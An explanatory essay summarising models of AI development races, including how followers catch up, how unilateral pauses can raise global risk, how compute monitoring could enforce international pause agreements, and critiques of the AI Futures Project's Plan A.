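Suppose a leading developer has a hazard of 2% a month and a rival has 1%, and all danger ends when the leader finishes in ten months. The cumulative hazard is 0.30, so the chance of catastrophe is 25.9%. If the leader instead takes 20 months at a hazard of 0.8% a month, its own cumulative hazard falls from 0.20 to 0.16, but the rival's rises from 0.10 to 0.20, and the chance of catastrophe rises to 30.2%.

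### How a follower catches up

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, adds a foreign rival to his takeoff model. The rival starts six months behind the leader and advances by doing its own research and picking up the leader's methods. Picking up the leader's methods closes 10.6% of the remaining capability gap each month and initially accounts for 81% of the rival's progress.

If the leader halts, the follower has less and less left to learn from it. Let G₀ be the gap at that moment, δ the share of the gap that learning from the leader closes each month, and a the speed of the follower's own research. If a is constant, the follower catches up after

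T = ln(1 + u) / δ, where u = δG₀ / a

The ratio u compares the two sources of progress when the leader halts. If u = 3.9, a follower that was keeping pace six months behind catches up in 12 months. It closes 69% of the gap in the first six months and the rest in the next six.

Gan inferred how much the follower learns from the leader, rather than measuring it, by working backwards from the AI Futures Project's judgments of a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time. In the simple formula, those two figures imply that 80% of the follower's initial progress comes from the leader. With the same catch-up time, a four-month lead would imply 94% and an eight-month lead 58%.

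The leader can gain time by slowing the follower. In Gan's model, halving the rate at which the follower learns from the leader, for example through better security, adds 2.9 months to the catch-up time. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, as chip controls might, adds 1.3 months.

A leader that slows down without stopping can stay ahead indefinitely if it keeps at least 0.86% of its compute on capability research. If it keeps only 0.5%, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months.

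### Domestic rules that raise global risk

The next table shows what happens if the leader adopts various rules while the follower races. The follower gains safety knowledge half as fast as the leader does at full speed. In the first three columns of figures, all danger ends when either country completes the takeoff, perhaps because the winner uses its AI to make the other's safe. In the last column, the follower also completes its takeoff.

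| Leader's policy | Global risk | Leader causes it | Follower causes it | Global risk if both takeoffs finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 80% | 67% | 13% | 99% |
| 12-month pause, capability compute moves to safety | 29% | 19% | 10% | 94% |
| 12-month pause, all compute serves customers | 71% | 53% | 18% | 96% |
| 5% of compute for capability, 25% for safety | 41% | 11% | 31% | 86% |
| 0.85% for capability, 25% for safety | 67% | 4% | 64% | 67% |
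| Monthly limit on risk | 97% | 49% | 47% | 99% |
| Only older models for AI research | 87% | 51% | 36% | 97% |

If one ignores the follower, the monthly limit lowers the leader's own risk from 75% to 65%, and the rule on older models lowers it to 68%. With the follower racing, the monthly limit raises the global risk from 80% to 97%, and the rule on older models raises it to 87%.

Converted from these probabilities, the leader's cumulative hazard falls from 1.39 to 1.05 under the monthly limit, while the follower's rises from about 0.2 to about 2.5. The leader causes the catastrophe in 49% of cases, below its standalone probability of 65%, partly because the follower's catastrophe often comes first.

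Both rules do harm because they slow the leader mostly near the end of the takeoff. This gives the follower, which has less safety knowledge, time to get close to the leader at high capability, where each month is most dangerous. Fixed compute shares spread the delay over the whole takeoff, but even they can slow the leader too much. At a 0.85% capability share, the leader almost never causes a catastrophe, but the takeoff lasts 47 months and the follower causes one in 64% of cases.

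The results for the pause depend heavily on whether the leader's arrival ends the follower's danger. If it doesn't, the pause that moves compute to safety lowers the global risk only from 99% to 94%. Without a pause, the risk would also fall to 94% if the follower gained safety knowledge as fast as the leader does at full speed. Combining the two would lower it to 62%. If the follower instead adopted half of the leader's safety progress on top of its own, the risk with the pause would be 47%.

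Binder warns that publishing a safety technique can lead a reckless actor to deploy sooner. This warning does not apply to this follower, because it races regardless of what the leader publishes.

### Rivals that respond

Gan's simulated follower does not react to the leader's restraint, but real rivals might. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models competing firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of being first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Safety lowers the risk of doom but delays AGI.

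If the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms shift more of them toward speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in an account by UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

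Giving every firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner. Below the critical number of firms, it can also make AGI safer on arrival because firms spend some of the extra resources on safety, but above that number it makes AGI more dangerous.

AGI that arrives sooner but is less likely to cause a catastrophe can look worse over a short period. Suppose AGI arrives at a rate of 10% a year and has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. The five-year risk is 0.2 × (1 − e^(−0.5)), or 7.9%. If extra resources double the rate of arrival but cut the chance of catastrophe to 15%, the five-year risk rises to 9.5%, while the eventual risk falls from 20% to 15%.

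In this model, if one firm credibly commits to moving more slowly and safely, its competitors slow down too. One developer's pause could then lower the hazard from the others, a possibility that Gan's simulations exclude by assumption.

Whether one firm's pause leads its rivals to pause depends on whether they can see it. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each decide when to stop for good. The hazard depends only on the more advanced firm's technology, and it disappears once both have stopped. Once the danger is high enough relative to the profits from further progress, each firm wants to stop if and only if the other does.

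If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race always ends at or before a definite level of technology, provided that the profits from going further eventually fail to justify the risk. If the news arrives slowly enough, both firms may race forever, which makes catastrophe certain. Faster monitoring doesn't always help, because when each firm suspects that the other may never stop, quicker news also means that a firm loses less by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped first.

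Heads of AI companies have described this problem. Fudenberg and Koh report that in January 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would advocate a pause if every competitor joined. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed that this would be better for the world, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

### An agreement with a clock

If both of Gan's countries pause capability research and continue safety research, neither falls behind. A joint 12-month pause lowers the global risk from 80% to 27%, about the same level as when only the leader pauses. But the leader cannot pause alone for more than 12 months without losing its lead, while a joint pause can last longer. A joint pause of 24 months lowers the risk to 7%, and one of 36 months lowers it to 2.3%. These figures assume that both sides comply and that the first arrival ends all danger. If both takeoffs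 have to finish, the risk after a joint 24-month pause is 79%.

Each country could secretly resume research during the pause. The capability gap stays fixed, but compute doubles every six months, so a follower that starts cheating later catches up faster. Catching up takes 12 months if it starts cheating at the beginning of the pause, 8.6 months if it starts after a year and 5.7 months if it starts after two years. Inspectors who need ten months to discover cheating would be fast enough at the beginning but too slow a year later.

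Gan asks how long both countries would still want to pay for enough monitoring. He scores the outcomes for each country as follows:

| Outcome for a country | Payoff |
|---|---|
| It cheats and the rival does not respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both countries pause | 2.5 |
| Both countries race | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival advances | 0.6 |

Inspectors discover cheating at a rate of m per month. Discovery works like a hazard rate, so the chance that a cheater escapes for w months is e^(−mw). A country that gets caught ends up in a race worth 1.0. Cheating does not pay as long as

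3.2 × e^(−mw) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw)) ≤ 2.5

This requires mw to be at least 0.383, or a 32% chance of catching the cheater in time. Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27 × m, and neither will accept a loss of more than 1.5, the difference between pausing together and racing. This limits m to 0.056, so they need at least 0.383/0.056, or about 6.9 months, to respond. The follower's catch-up time falls below that at month 18.9, after which voluntary cooperation is no longer possible.

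In this model, monitoring can deter cheating even when most attempts would succeed. At the minimum level of monitoring, a cheater succeeds 68% of the time. Even if both countries put everything they gain from the agreement into monitoring, they would catch slightly less than half of the attempts that begin at the start.

| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which cooperation is possible |
|---|---|
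| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never possible |
| Responding takes two months after discovery | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Follower has the leader's compute but is six months behind | Never possible |
| Equal countries, where a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |

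Under matched safety research, inspectors also verify that the follower does as much safety research as the leader. This makes the joint pause safer, so both countries gain more from the agreement and have less reason to cheat. With monitoring at half the cost, the game no longer applies by month 31.8, because so little of the planned 36-month pause remains that the leader would restart before a cheater could catch up. Cooperation does not break down at that point.

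### What depends on the assumed payoffs

The catch-up times and the comparison of domestic rules come from the takeoff model and don't depend on the payoffs, but the dates on which cooperation ends do. Gan says no evidence guides the values he assigns to survival and to control over the future, and he chose the monitoring cost for illustration.

The payoffs assume a 10% risk of catastrophe if both countries pause and 40% if both race. In the takeoff model, the corresponding risks are 2.3% and 80%. At that 80% risk, a race is worth −0.2 to each country, while waiting as a rival cheats is worth at least zero. The leader would rather wait, so its threat to resume research isn't credible and no amount of monitoring deters cheating. After 6.1 months of safety research, the risk from a race is low enough to make the threat credible, but cooperation is then possible only until month 10.4.

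If a full-speed takeoff carried a lower risk of 25%, the leader would respond to cheating from the first day. But both countries would then gain less from avoiding a race, and at the baseline monitoring cost they would stop cooperating almost immediately.

Gan also assumes that a follower gains a decisive advantage as soon as it passes the paused leader. In his simulation, a follower that cheats from the start passes the leader during a 36-month pause, but the leader restarts and still completes the takeoff first. If only finishing first matters, the follower has little reason to cheat.

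### Plan A

The AI Futures Project proposes a much longer agreement. In July 2026 it published a scenario called Plan A. Its *AI 2040* describes the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race, pause AI development in 2035 at the level of top human experts, and resume it in 2040. Without the agreement, superintelligence would arrive in 2030.

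According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the two countries would locate about 98.5% of existing chips and move them to data centers that both sides can inspect, where all new chips would also go. They would raise a shared ceiling on AI capability until the pause, then use expert-level AI inside secure data centers to work out how to align its successors.

The plan argues against pausing for much longer, on the expectation that the agreement will eventually fail. Cheaper chips and better algorithms would also make it easier to build dangerous AI in secret. Astral Codex Ten adds that other dangers accumulate during a delay, which is also the reason in Binder's model.

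Plan A's five-year pause is more than three times as long as the 18.9 months in Gan's example. The plan also makes the two countries more alike, since both can use the same research, and Gan finds that cooperation between equals ends sooner. But Gan assumes that a cheater has access to compute that keeps doubling, which Plan A tries to prevent.

Controlling new chips matters as much as finding existing hidden ones. By Gan's formula for progress, a secret project that starts with 1.5% of a leading developer's research compute and doubles it every six months needs about three years to make as much progress as a full-speed developer makes in the first year of the takeoff. That is well within the pause. If the project never gets another chip, it needs almost 12 years. The AI Futures Project likewise estimates that a project using the hidden 1.5% of chips would need more than a decade to become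 decisive.

The agreement could also collapse openly. Friedman reports in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that individual authors give Plan A a 3–15% chance of happening and estimate about a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. If the hazard of failure is constant, it is 6.5% a year, so about a third of such agreements would fail before the pause began in 2035 and just under half would last until 2040. If one failure in five led to catastrophe, the resulting hazard of catastrophe would be 1.3% a year, higher than either of the background hazards in Binder's examples.

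This hazard is also the main difference between Plan A and "Plan S", which stops AI development first and resumes it much later, if at all. In a passage quoted in *A Short Summary of AI 2040*, the authors say people should prefer Plan S if they think the agreement is stable and that more capable AI would help little with safety or be too dangerous. They favor Plan A because they expect even a well-implemented Plan S to break down within a decade or so, before researchers have had help from expert-level AI.

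A collapse of the agreement could be more dangerous the later it happens. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that the plan restricts software progress while compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. By the AI Futures Project's own estimate, each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year might take two weeks if the agreement broke down in 2033, and less than a day if it broke down in 2040.

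The plan addresses this by ensuring that the compute is destroyed if the agreement collapses. China would build its new data centers in Canada, and the United States would build its own in Mongolia. If the agreement ended, each side would destroy its machines before its rival could seize them. In *A Short Summary of AI 2040*, Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the plan, accepts that building so many data centers makes sense only if secret projects are a serious concern and both the inspections and the threat of mutual destruction are reliable.

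*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* doubts that governments would accept such a threat without first agreeing on rules for settling disputes. Radar can detect a missile launch, but experts may disagree about whether an AI project is dangerous. A country that depended less on AI could also trigger the destruction to weaken its rival. It adds that inspecting nearly all AI use would give governments enormous powers of surveillance.

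One of the plan's authors replied that research transparency and the threat of mutual destruction would still improve on the status quo, even if governments had to settle disputes case by case.

The critic also questions whether China would think it needed an agreement, since it might close the gap with the United States. The author answered that a country has more reason to want a deal when it is falling behind, so American interest would grow if China caught up. In Gan's model, though, a follower six months behind catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12 if it has as much compute as the leader, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. A smaller gap could therefore make the United States more willing to sign an agreement but also make that agreement harder to enforce.
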